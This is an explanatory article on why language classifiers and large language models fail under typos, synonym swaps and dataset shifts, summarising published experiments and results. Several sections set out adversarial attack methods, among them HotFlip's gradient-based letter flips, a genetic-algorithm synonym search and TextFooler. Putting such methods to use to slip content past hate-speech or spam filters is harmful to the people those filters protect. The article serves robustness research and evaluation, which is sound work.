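# Why language systems fail on small input changes and on new datasets

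## What does it mean for a language system to be robust?

Robustness is the degree to which a language system keeps answering correctly when its input differs from the examples used to train and test it. The difference can be as small as one misplaced letter or as large as a different kind of text. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have studied both cases most closely in classifiers, which assign a text to one of a few categories.

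In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) describe a classifier that correctly labelled a line from a film review, "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness", as positive. Swapping two letters to make "beuatiful" changed the label to negative, as did dropping the "o" from "downbeat". One of the classifiers they attacked was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It labelled 90.3% of unedited film reviews correctly, but its accuracy fell to 64.1% when the researchers searched each review for a swap of two neighbouring letters that would cause an error.

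In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) changed the subject matter of the reviews rather than the spelling. They trained BERT on 3,400 film reviews from IMDb. It correctly classified 90.2% of other IMDb reviews, but 80.0% of Amazon reviews of items such as appliances, beauty products and software.

These models are old, and classifying film reviews has since become easy. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, tested nine openly available language models on a sample of 100 IMDb reviews, presenting each review in 24 ways that should not affect the answer. Accuracy was between 95% and 97%. Depending on the model, 81% to 94% of the reviews got the same answer all 24 times. Unlike the attack on BERT, however, this experiment did not search for the most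 damaging change, so the results are not directly comparable.

### How a model gets its test score

To build a classifier of this kind, researchers collect texts, ask people to label each one with the correct answer, and split the collection, usually at random. They train the model on one part, the training set, and score it on the held-out part, the test set. A random split gives both parts the same mix of topics, writing styles and labelling habits, so the test score is a fair estimate of accuracy on more text of the same kind, but not on other text. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, point out that most NLP evaluation assumes the training and test text come from the same source. Text from the same source as the training data is in-distribution, text from another source is out-of-distribution, and the difference between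 the two is a distribution shift. BERT scored 90.2% on in-distribution text and 80.0% on out-of-distribution text.

Google pretrained BERT on a large body of general text, and the researchers then trained it further on labelled film reviews, a step known as fine-tuning. Users of the large language models of 2026 can skip that step by prompting the model. They write an instruction ("Is this review positive or negative?"), add the review and take the answer from the model's reply. Prompting makes it harder to tell what is outside the training set, since outsiders seldom know which texts went into such a model. It also adds a new source of variation, the wording of the instruction.

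Most models of either sort process subword tokens rather than whole words. These tokens are words or pieces of words that an algorithm picks out from the statistics of letter sequences. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), explains that any fixed list of words will have gaps, because new words keep turning up however much text one collects. A model can put together an unfamiliar word from subword tokens, but a misspelling like "beuatiful" will typically reach the model as a string of odd fragments instead of a familiar token.

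Much of the evidence on robustness comes from four tasks. One is sentiment classification, the task in the examples above, in which a system decides whether a text is favourable or unfavourable.

In natural language inference (NLI), a model predicts whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). For example, if students are inside a lecture hall, they must be indoors and cannot be on the soccer field. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known dataset, Stanford's SNLI, which has 570,152 sentence pairs. The first sentence in each pair is a photo caption. MNLI has the same format but draws on several genres, including telephone conversations and letters.

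Reading comprehension means answering questions about a passage. In SQuAD, the passages come from Wikipedia and each answer is a stretch of text from the passage. The usual dataset for grade-school mathematics is GSM8K, which has about 8,500 word problems with numerical answers.

### One definition, two ways to test it

A definition wide enough for both the typo and the Amazon reviews comes from Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, a survey of the field. Write x for an input, y for its correct label and f for the model. The model trains on pairs (x, y) from a distribution D. The researcher then tests it on pairs (x′, y′) from a different distribution D′ and computes

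$$\text{robust accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim D'}\,[\,f(x')=y'\,]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the model's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, and E is the average over D′, so the formula gives the expected share of correct answers on the new data. With IMDb as D and the Amazon reviews as D′, the estimate for BERT is 80.0%. A model has a separate robust accuracy for each D′, so the claim that a model "is robust" is incomplete unless it specifies the distribution. Wang and colleagues add that the definition suits tasks with a fixed set of answers. For open-ended writing, it is much less clear how to judge whether f(x′) matches y′.

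They sort the research by how people construct D′. One way is to edit the existing test set. Each edit, called a perturbation, may change a letter, a word or a whole sentence. An advantage is that each edited text can be compared with its original, so if the system's answer changes, the researcher knows which edit caused it.

The weak point is y′, because researchers usually don't label the edited text afresh. They assume that the edit is label-preserving, meaning that the correct answer is still the same, and carry the old label over. This is fairly safe for single typos. In a human check by Pruthi and colleagues, the original sentiment label still fit 48 of 50 attacked reviews that the classifier had got wrong, compared with 49 of 50 unedited reviews. Synonyms are riskier. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to replace words with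 synonyms in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. In one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities". Because "hierarchy of needs" is the name of Maslow's theory, even a psychology student might hesitate over the new version.

Even the original labels are human judgements. For one SNLI sentence about a happy woman in a fairy costume, three of the five labellers chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. Some researchers also make small edits that deliberately change the correct answer, and a robust model must then change its answer too.

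The other way to construct D′ is to use different texts instead of editing the existing ones. Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on SST-2, a set of short reviews by professional critics, and tested them on IMDb's full-length reviews by ordinary viewers, then did the reverse. D′ can also be text in a different dialect, or a dataset for the same task that another team collected separately. Maintaining accuracy on a separately collected dataset is called cross-dataset generalisation. The model may not train on D′ beforehand, because adapting a model to a target known in advance is a separate line of research, called domain adaptation. Natural data avoids the risk that an artificial edit makes the label wrong, but the vocabulary, length, topic and annotators all change at once, which makes a drop in accuracy hard to explain.

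### Random typos and the worst typo

Anyone who tests with edits has to decide which edits to make. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set out the choice for image classifiers, and it carries over to text. The tester can draw edits at random, ideally about as often as they occur in real life, and take the average. Or the tester can search, for each input, for the edit that does this particular model the most harm. An input found by such a search is an adversarial example. If N(x) is a source of random edits to x, and A(x) is the set of all edits the tester allows, the two scores are

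$$\text{average case} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N(x)}\,[\,f(x')=y\,]$$

$$\text{worst case} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\min_{x'\in A(x)}\,[\,f(x')=y\,]$$

Suppose a review allows 200 one-letter edits and only one of them produces a wrong answer. The model is right 99.5% of the time when the edit is chosen at random, but it scores zero under the search because the second formula takes the minimum over all the edits. If every review in a test set had one such edit, a model could score very well on the first measure and still get zero on the second.

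Pruthi and colleagues ran the second kind of search. They allowed four types of edit: swapping two neighbouring letters, dropping a letter, adding one, or replacing one with its neighbour on the keyboard. They edited only the inner letters of words with at least four letters, and left very common words unchanged. They tried every permitted edit until the label flipped. With all four types allowed, one edit per review lowered BERT's accuracy to 45.8%. Trying every combination of two edits would have taken too much computation, so they fixed the most promising first edit and searched only for a second, which lowered accuracy to 24.6%. A more thorough search could only have lowered that figure.

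Searching for damaging typos does much more harm than adding typos at random, partly because random typos often fall on words that barely affect the model's prediction. Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) found in *Adv-BERT* that typos in informative words reduced BERT's accuracy more than typos elsewhere.

Researchers disagree about which kind of test to focus on. Hendrycks and colleagues chose natural shifts because they consider adversarial examples often remote from real-world performance. Chang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Adversarial Examples in Natural Language Processing*, argue for worst-case testing. People try to get past filters for hateful posts, and one rare error can be serious even when nobody is trying to cause it. In 2017 Facebook's translation software turned a man's Arabic "Good morning" post into a Hebrew phrase meaning "Attack them", and Israeli police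 held him for several hours. The sensible choice of test seems to depend on the use. Spammers deliberately try to evade a spam filter, while a program that sorts product reviews for a market researcher mostly has to handle typing mistakes.

### Accuracy kept and accuracy lost

Researchers can also report the result in more than one way. Perturbed accuracy is the share of correct answers on the edited inputs. The drop is how far that share falls below clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on unedited inputs. The two measures are easy to confuse, and they can rank the same two models in opposite orders. The table compares BERT with a much simpler network that processes text letter by letter, using the one-edit results of Pruthi and colleagues.

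| Attack and model | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Drop in points | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter swap, BERT | 90.3% | 64.1% | 26.2 | 29% |
| Letter swap, letter-based network | 70.3% | 53.6% | 16.7 | 24% |
| Any of the four edits, BERT | 90.3% | 45.8% | 44.5 | 49% |
| Any of the four edits, letter-based network | 70.3% | 32.6% | 37.7 | 54% |

When letters are swapped, BERT gets more of the edited reviews right, but it loses more accuracy, both in percentage points and as a share of its clean accuracy. When all four edits are allowed, BERT still loses more points but a smaller share. So "the drop" is ambiguous unless we know how the researcher calculated it.

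Recent models show the same effect in a more extreme form. In the synonym test by Kostić and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b fell by 9.7 points from 86.1% on MMLU, while Meta's much smaller Llama-3.2-1B fell by only 0.9 from 25.7%. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing earns about 25%. The small model was already close to that level, so its stability is no reason to choose it. In image recognition, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that newer networks made considerably fewer errors on corrupted pictures than older ones, but their measure of relative decline suggested that robustness had, if anything, got worse.

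A third measure, consistency, is whether the model's answer stays the same, regardless of whether it is correct. The 81% to 94% that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report for film reviews measures consistency by a strict standard, since one deviation across 24 versions of a review counts as a failure. If the models' errors had fallen at random across the versions, only 33% to 54% of the reviews would have passed. A program that answered "positive" to everything would be perfectly consistent, so consistency should be reported alongside accuracy. Perturbed accuracy is the most direct guide for choosing a model, while the drop in accuracy is more useful for studying what an edit does. Both are hard to interpret without the clean score.

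### How two failures came to share a name

Chang and colleagues make the plainest statement that the typo and the product reviews belong together, in the summary of a tutorial they taught at EMNLP, a major NLP conference, in November 2021. They write that many systems are vulnerable to small perturbations and do not generalise well across datasets, and they call the two problems together "this lack of robustness". They also suggest that both arise because models rely on spurious cues, which are features that predict the label in one dataset but fail elsewhere. If they are right, a remedy for one problem might help with the other.

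Wang and colleagues were more careful. Their formula covers both artificial edits and natural shifts, but they noted that researchers had hardly examined whether robustness to the first carries over to the second. The formula cannot answer that question, because it would cover both kinds of failure even if they were unrelated.

Some papers on large language models still use "robustness" for both problems. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, put typos, paraphrases and distribution shifts under one definition, although they also describe robustness as "not a monolithic property". Others use a narrower definition, such as *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which limits the word to correct behaviour under small changes to the input. By that definition, a classifier that handled every typo but failed on a new dataset, such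 as Amazon reviews, would still be robust.

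## Why do misspellings and swapped letters cause errors?

For most language models, the problem starts with the tokeniser, a separate program that splits text into subword tokens before the model receives it. One misplaced letter can change where the tokeniser splits the text.

### How one typo turns a word into fragments

Many tokenisers use byte-pair encoding. To build a vocabulary, the program splits a large collection of text into single characters, joins the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new unit, and repeats this tens of thousands of times, saving the joins in order. When new text comes in, it splits every word into characters and applies the saved joins in the same order.

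Take a toy list with only five joins: e+l, m+el, t+e, te+d and mel+ted. The word "melted" goes through these steps and ends up as one token:

m e l t e d → m el t e d → mel t e d → mel te d → mel ted → melted

Now swap the last two letters:

m e l t d e → m el t d e → mel t d e

The process stops there because the "t" no longer comes just before an "e", and the last two joins depended on joining those letters. With a real list, the process would probably join the "d" to the "e", but it would still not produce "melted".

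For each token, the model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it learned in training. The embedding of "melted" reflects the many sentences in which that word occurred. The embedding of "mel" comes from other words, perhaps "melody" or "melon", and a lone "t" carries almost no meaning. Nothing in the input marks the four pieces as a misspelled "melted", so the model has to infer the word from its context. It often succeeds, because web text is full of typos, but not always. In one example from *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), adding typing errors to a mathematics problem lengthened it from 48 tokens to 63 and changed the model's answer from 14, which was correct, to 4, a number it had copied from the problem.

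### Models that process single letters fail too

Early work on translation suggests that fragments are not the whole explanation, because misspellings also cause errors in models that take in letters one at a time. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, added errors to TED talks and had three systems translate them into English. One system worked letter by letter, one used subword tokens, and one built a representation of each word from its letters. The table gives their results for German in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

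| Errors in the German text | Letter by letter | Subword tokens | Words built from letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 34.2 | 34.8 |
| Real human errors | 12.7 | 10.7 | 14.0 |
| One swap per word | 5.7 | 3.4 | 9.3 |
| One keyboard slip per word | 3.0 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| All letters scrambled | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The subword system did worst with swaps and keyboard slips, as one would expect if fragments do extra damage, but the other two also became nearly useless. These tests are extreme, though, since hardly anyone makes a typing error in every word. The human errors came from lists of recorded misspellings that covered only about 40% of the words, so we can't tell from the rows which kind of error is worst. Still, a German speaker had no trouble translating a scrambled paragraph that the subword system left mostly in scrambled German.

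Belinkov and Bisk then trained the third system on noisy text. After training on keyboard slips, it scored 33.3 on keyboard slips but only 13.9 on human errors, no better than before. After training on human errors, it scored 34.6 on those and 4.8 on keyboard slips. It had apparently learned to handle particular kinds of errors, not misspellings in general. Even the 34.6 overstates how well it handled human errors, because the training and test errors came from the same lists. Results were more encouraging in a follow-up, *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), where training on a mixture of artificial errors recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU lost to natural ones.

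The errors in these experiments were random. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) presents a quick way to find the most damaging letter change. The method was tested on a classifier that processed news items letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. The classifier labelled an item about the 100th birthday of Soweto, a South African township, as world news with 57% confidence. When "mood" was changed to "mooP", it chose science and technology with 95% confidence.

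The method needs access to the model's internals. Write each character of the text as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking which letter it is, so that $x_{ij}^{(a)}=1$ when the j-th character of the i-th word is the letter a. Let J be the loss, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The derivative of J with respect to an entry tells the attacker how fast the loss would rise if that entry grew slightly. Replacing a with b takes the entry for a from 1 to 0 and the entry for b from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

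$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}}$$

The attacker computes this estimate for every position and every possible new letter, and picks the largest value. One forward and one backward run of the model give all the derivatives, whereas testing each replacement separately would take 13,800 runs for a 200-character text and a 70-symbol alphabet. The estimates are less accurate than separate tests because a derivative describes the effect of a very small change, and swapping one letter for another is a much larger one. To choose several changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues kept the ten most promising sequences of edits at each stage and extended those.

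Changing up to a tenth of the characters was enough to make the classifier assign a wrong label with at least 90% confidence to more than 90% of the items. Causing a misclassification at any confidence level took changes to 4.18% of the characters on average, or about eight letters in a 200-character item, so an error from a single changed letter, as in "mooP", is unusual. The changes barely affected human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.7%.

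Ebrahimi and colleagues also compared the model's representations of changed words with those of other words. After "local" became "loral", the words with the most similar representations were "moral" and "coral". For "taln", formerly "talk", they were "tall" and "tale". The original word was not among the five nearest in either case. A letter-based model computes a representation for any string, and a misspelled word's representation can easily be closest to that of the wrong word. The more general cause of errors therefore seems to be that a typo moves the word's representation to the wrong place. Breaking the word into odd tokens is one way this can happen.

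Models that build words from letters may still be less affected by misspellings. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, made one small spelling or capitalisation change per input and compared BERT with ELMo, an older model that builds words from letters. On a task of sorting questions by type, BERT's score fell 15.8 points, from 90.4 to 74.6, and ELMo's fell 8.8 points, from 84.8 to 76.0, which left them almost level. In a separate check, people judged that 94% of texts with such edits or minor grammatical slips were understandable and kept their meaning.

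### Typos in a tenth of the words

All of these models are now outdated. Zhu and colleagues ran the most detailed recent test, on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two OpenAI models. They tested three kinds of noise. Keyboard noise replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, swaps reverse two adjacent letters, and filler adds phrases such as "um" or "you know" but leaves the other words unchanged. For keyboard noise and swaps, they made the error at one random letter in each chosen word.

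The experiments used four benchmarks: BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), PIQA (physical common sense), HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) and GSM8K (grade-school math problems). The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from 2026, when noise affected a tenth of the words.

| Benchmark | Clean | Keyboard noise | Swaps | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 87.8% | 80.3% | 81.2% | 87.0% |
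| PIQA | 89.2% | 72.5% | 72.1% | 88.4% |
| HellaSwag | 86.3% | 69.3% | 70.8% | 87.3% |
| GSM8K | 84.5% | 70.6% | 56.9% | 84.0% |

Filler also did almost no harm to the other three open models, while damaged letters greatly reduced their accuracy. With noise in 30% of the words, Qwen3.5-9B solved only 19% of the mathematics problems with keyboard noise and 16% with swaps. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, lost less accuracy. On 100 GSM8K problems, its score fell by one point with keyboard noise and 13 points with swaps.

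Keyboard noise and letter swaps both hurt the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 more when its extended reasoning, which users can switch on or off, was on. Averaged over the four benchmarks, keyboard noise lowered accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning off, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with reasoning on. Swaps lowered it by less, 5.0 points with reasoning off and 8.7 with it on. The effect of reasoning is surprising, since extra reasoning could help the model work out what a misspelled word must be. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps.

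This is weak evidence. Each average is based on 400 questions, so the margin of error is about four points either way, and the order is reversed on PIQA, where keyboard noise lowered the score by 16 points with reasoning off and 8 with it on. It is safer to conclude that reasoning did not protect the model.

### Is fragmentation really the cause?

Typos make a prompt longer as well as more unusual, because word fragments take up more tokens. To separate the two effects, Zhu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 500 GSM8K problems, each in five versions. For one version, they added neutral words until it had as many tokens as the versions with typos. Fragmentation here is the number of new tokens the noise introduced, divided by the length of the clean prompt.

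| Version | Tokens | Fragmentation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59 | 0.000 | 69.4% |
| Filler | 63 | 0.010 | 68.6% |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 0.010 | 66.2% |
| Keyboard noise | 62 | 0.080 | 64.2% |
| Swaps | 62 | 0.079 | 68.2% |

Models scored slightly lower with keyboard noise than with padding of the same length, which fits the theory, but the gap was two points, or ten problems out of 500. The results for swapped letters don't fit, because the swaps fragmented the text just as much, yet models scored higher with them than with padding. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and rely instead on a statistical analysis of 4,160 cases that the models had got right on clean text. One standard deviation more fragmentation multiplied the odds of an error by 1.93, or by 2.84 after adjusting for length. However, that analysis mixes light and heavy noise, so fragmentation may partly reflect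 the number of damaged words.

With the same model, benchmark and noise rate, keyboard noise lowers the score by 18 points in the main results, 5 in this control and 38 in a smaller experiment on 100 problems. Differences between samples and prompts presumably explain some of the variation, but it is so wide that no single figure is a reliable estimate of the loss.

Another comparison shows that something matters more than the number of fragments. Zhu and colleagues imitated the mistakes of text-scanning software, which confuses similar-looking characters. On GSM8K, these errors broke the text into more fragments than swapped letters did, but they hurt accuracy less. Llama-3.3-70B scored 95% on clean text, 91% with scanning errors and 79% with swaps. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to scanning errors producing fragments the model has seen in training. This is plausible, but they did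 not test it directly.

Zhu and colleagues also examined what fragments do inside the model. At each layer, a language model updates its representation of a token by mixing in information from other tokens, in proportions called attention weights. Damaged tokens received a disproportionate share of attention, which Zhu and colleagues call attention diversion. A typo could therefore do harm by corrupting a token's content or by drawing attention away from the rest of the problem.

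To tell these apart, they processed each problem in a clean and a swapped version and transplanted parts of the clean run into the noisy one. They transplanted the attention pattern alone, the token embeddings alone, or both, and computed

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{restored}} - A_{\text{noisy}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{noisy}}}$$

where A is accuracy. A value of 100% means that the transplant undid all the damage, and a negative value means that it made things worse. Each model answered 100 GSM8K problems.

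| Model | Points lost to swaps | Attention restored | Content restored | Both restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | −41% | +56% | +71% |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | −25% | +25% | +54% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | −59% | −27% | +45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | −164% | +21% | −50% |

Restoring clean attention alone hurt performance in all four models, and in all but Mistral the drop was larger than chance would explain. Clean attention directs the model to the right positions, but the tokens there are still wrong. Restoring the content alone clearly helped only Llama, while restoring both clearly helped three of the four models. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the damage to attention and the damage to content are linked, and that repairing only one is not enough.

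The experiment is clever but rough. Restoring both perfectly would be the same as giving the model the clean problem, so recovery should be close to 100%. Actual recovery is well below that, which suggests that the transplant itself does some damage. For instance, when a clean word lines up with three fragments, the procedure writes that word into all three positions.

### When the typo lands on a number

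Mathematics problems pose a more basic difficulty because the noise also changed digits. Zhu and colleagues examined 237 cases that the four open models had solved before the swaps. The answer became wrong in 77% of cases where a swap hit a number and 33% of cases where none did. Once the researchers accounted for this, neither the share of damaged tokens nor the amount of diverted attention helped predict errors.

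The researchers explain that a number usually appears once in a problem and the model cannot reconstruct it from the context. That is true, but a simpler explanation is that a swap can change the problem itself. If it turns 48 into 84, a model that solves the new problem correctly is still marked wrong, because the researchers kept the old answer. Such an edit is not label-preserving, so part of the drop in GSM8K scores comes from changed questions rather than model errors. This may also be why swaps lowered all four open models' scores more than keyboard noise did on GSM8K, while the two did about equal harm on the other benchmarks. Swapping two digits always leaves a plausible number, whereas a keyboard slip can replace a digit with a letter and make the error visible.

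Changed numbers don't explain all the errors. A third of the answers were wrong even when the swaps missed the numbers. The other three benchmarks depend much less on exact figures, so Qwen3.5-9B's losses there, about 7 to 17 points, better indicate how much misspellings hurt a model of this size.

A related test used mathematics problems that contain an irrelevant sentence. Damaging the relevant part lowered scores by 21 points, though some of that drop may again come from altered numbers. The same amount of damage to the irrelevant sentence lowered scores by only 2.5 points, which is within the range of chance. This means that fragments do little harm merely by being present and attracting attention, and that the harm comes from losing the information the damaged words carried.

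### Repairs that did not work

Zhu and colleagues tried several ways to offset the effect of typos without retraining the model. They ran a spell-checker, warned the model that the text might contain typos, asked it to correct the text before answering, and had the much larger Llama-3.3-70B correct the text instead. The table shows how much each method recovered for Llama-3.1-8B, on the same scale as before.

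| Repair | BoolQ, keyboard | BoolQ, swaps | GSM8K, keyboard | GSM8K, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker | +30% | −10% | +13% | −29% |
| Warning in the prompt | −150% | −80% | −25% | −50% |
| Model corrects the text itself | −600% | −620% | +50% | 0% |
| Larger model corrects the text | +114% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of these percentages rest on very few answers. On BoolQ, typos had lowered accuracy by about ten points on 100 questions, so a recovery of 30% is three more correct answers. The −600% reflects a much larger change. Accuracy fell from 73% to 13%, far below what random guessing would score on yes/no questions. Zhu and colleagues found that the model had rewritten parts of the passage that the question depended on.

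They also built a detector for damaged words, which worked fairly well, and paired it with a corrector that chose similar words from a dictionary. The corrector restored the original word 67% to 70% of the time, but accuracy did not clearly improve for any of the four models on either benchmark. A wrong correction can be worse than a typo because it gives the model a fluent sentence with a different meaning. No corrector can detect that 48 was changed to 84. A later section covers methods that train a model or a spelling corrector in advance, which have a better record.

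### Smaller losses on exam questions

*LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) found milder effects. It tested twelve open models, from 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four multiple-choice benchmarks, with typos, doubled letters or missing letters in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question. The table shows how typos affected five of the models on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge. Since guessing earns 25%, the last column gives the loss as a share of the accuracy above that level.

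| Model (parameters) | Clean | 10% of words | 50% of words | Points lost at 50% | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (1bn) | 46.0% | 44.7% | 40.5% | 5.5 | 26% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (4bn) | 68.7% | 65.9% | 58.1% | 10.6 | 24% |
| Gemma-7B (7bn) | 61.8% | 61.0% | 58.3% | 3.4 | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (8bn) | 68.0% | 66.2% | 60.9% | 7.1 | 17% |
| Phi-4 (14bn) | 76.9% | 74.6% | 70.1% | 6.8 | 13% |

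Kodavali and Singh see no clear link between model size and robustness. They are right if robustness is measured in points lost, since the smallest model in the table lost fewer than the largest. The larger models do somewhat better when the loss is measured as a share of the points each model could lose, though Gemma-7B lost a smaller share than a model twice its size. Kodavali and Singh suspect that the Phi models are less robust because Microsoft trained them largely on clean, synthetic text, but they did not test this.

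The other benchmarks gave mixed results. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, showed no trend, but most of the models were close to guessing on it. On MuSR, which requires reasoning about long stories, Phi-4 fell from 50.1% to 40.3%, while Mistral-7B-Instruct did not get worse. Gemma-2-2B's improvement on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, is almost certainly an artefact. Kodavali and Singh describe the model as robust because its score rose from 7.35% on clean text to 22% with typos, but 7.35% is lower than guessing would earn, so something probably went wrong in the clean run.

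The effect of typos can vary widely between studies, even for the same model. With typos in a tenth of the words, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 1.8 points on MMLU in Kodavali and Singh's study, but it lost 11 to 18 points from keyboard noise in the main results of Zhu and colleagues. One possible reason is that Kodavali and Singh left the answer options intact, so the model could still match a damaged question to a correctly spelled answer. Exam questions may also contain enough technical terms that losing one does little harm.

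### Patients and people without lawyers

The people most likely to send a model misspelled text may also most need a correct answer. In the United States, 27% of federal civil cases between 2000 and 2019 had at least one party without a lawyer. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, point out that legal benchmarks use questions that experts have already organized. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark of law exams, and put a typo in every fourth, third or second word.

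Accuracy generally fell for all three small OpenAI models that Lou and Shin tested, though not always steadily as typos increased, and the models' ranking changed. GPT-4.1-nano began several answers with "Likely a typo". Lou and Shin present this as a prompt for discussion, and the text was very heavily corrupted. In their own sample question, which is about contracts, "on demand" became "no demand", which changes the question's meaning.

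The medical evidence is more substantial. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited patient messages, some taken from an online forum and some written by GPT-4, and asked four models for advice: GPT-4, two versions of Llama-3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. They recorded whether each reply recommended managing the problem at home, seeing a clinician, or getting a further clinical resource such as a test. Because a model can give different advice when asked the same question twice, they subtracted that background variation.

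Typos changed the advice about managing at home in an extra 7.0% of cases, and stray spaces did so in an extra 6.4%. The changes went in both directions. For typos, the shift towards telling patients to stay at home was too small to distinguish from chance, although the models withdrew a recommendation to see a clinician slightly more often. Stray spaces had a clearer effect, raising the rate at which models wrongly switched to home care, judged against clinicians' answers, by 3.1 percentage points. Text entirely in lower case raised it by 4.6 points.

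Gourabathina and colleagues also tested diagnosis, using exam-style cases presented in full, in simulated conversations or as summaries. Typos lowered diagnostic accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points, and stray spaces lowered it by 6.7 to 9.1. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and a small model, Llama-3-8B, classified the advice, so the exact rates may not apply to the systems that patients use in 2026.

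## How can a synonym, a paraphrase or an added sentence change the answer?

Models also make errors on correctly spelled text, so broken-up words can't explain every failure. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) tested a classifier on a review that complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". The classifier labelled it negative with 78% confidence. They then changed "terrible" to "horrific" twice and to "horrifying" once, "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters", and the classifier labelled the new version positive with 60% confidence. All of the new words are ordinary English, and the review is still clearly negative.

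### Too many versions to try

Attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradient, which measures how the model's loss changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. The attacker shifts every pixel in the direction that increases the loss, by too little for a viewer to notice. This doesn't work for text, because there is no word one per cent of the way from "terrible" to "horrific" and readers can see every replacement. An attacker can still use derivatives to choose single swaps, as HotFlip does for letters, but this requires access to the model's internals.

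Trying every combination is not an option either. Suppose a sentence has 20 words and each has five acceptable substitutes. Counting the original word, there are six choices at each position, so the number of versions is

$$6^{20} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15}$$

Testing every version at a million per second would take about 116 years. An attacker therefore has to test a few and use the model's confidence scores to decide what to try next.

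Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a search modelled on natural selection. Their program makes 60 versions of a text, each with one word replaced. For each replacement, it takes the eight nearest words in a set of embeddings designed to keep synonyms together and antonyms apart, keeps the four that best fit the context, and picks the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label. If the classifier still labels every version correctly, the program combines pairs of the more promising ones, taking each word at random from one or the other, and then replaces another word in each combined text. It stops after 20 rounds.

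The attack fooled an older type of neural network on 97% of 1,000 IMDb reviews that the network had classified correctly, changing 14.7% of the words on average. It succeeded on 70% of 500 SNLI sentence pairs, where it could edit only the second sentence of each pair, which averages nine words, and change at most a quarter of those words.

### TextFooler, one word at a time

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, is faster because it settles on one replacement at a time and never goes back. It first deletes each word in turn to see how much the model's confidence drops. If X is the text, Y its correct label and $F_Y$ the model's confidence in that label, the importance of the word $w_i$ is

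$$I_i = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X \text{ without } w_i)$$

If the deletion alone changes the predicted label, the program adds the rise in confidence in the new label. It ignores very common words such as "the".

Starting with the most important word, TextFooler collects up to 50 close neighbours from the same kind of synonym embeddings and discards any that are a different part of speech. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and uses a separate model to check that the text still has a similar meaning. If any candidates that pass this check change the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the text closest to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the attacked model's confidence and moves on to the next word.

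The table shows BERT's results on 1,000 examples from each dataset. MR contains single sentences from film reviews, Yelp contains business reviews, and AG's News contains news items to sort by topic.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDb | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
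| AG's News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
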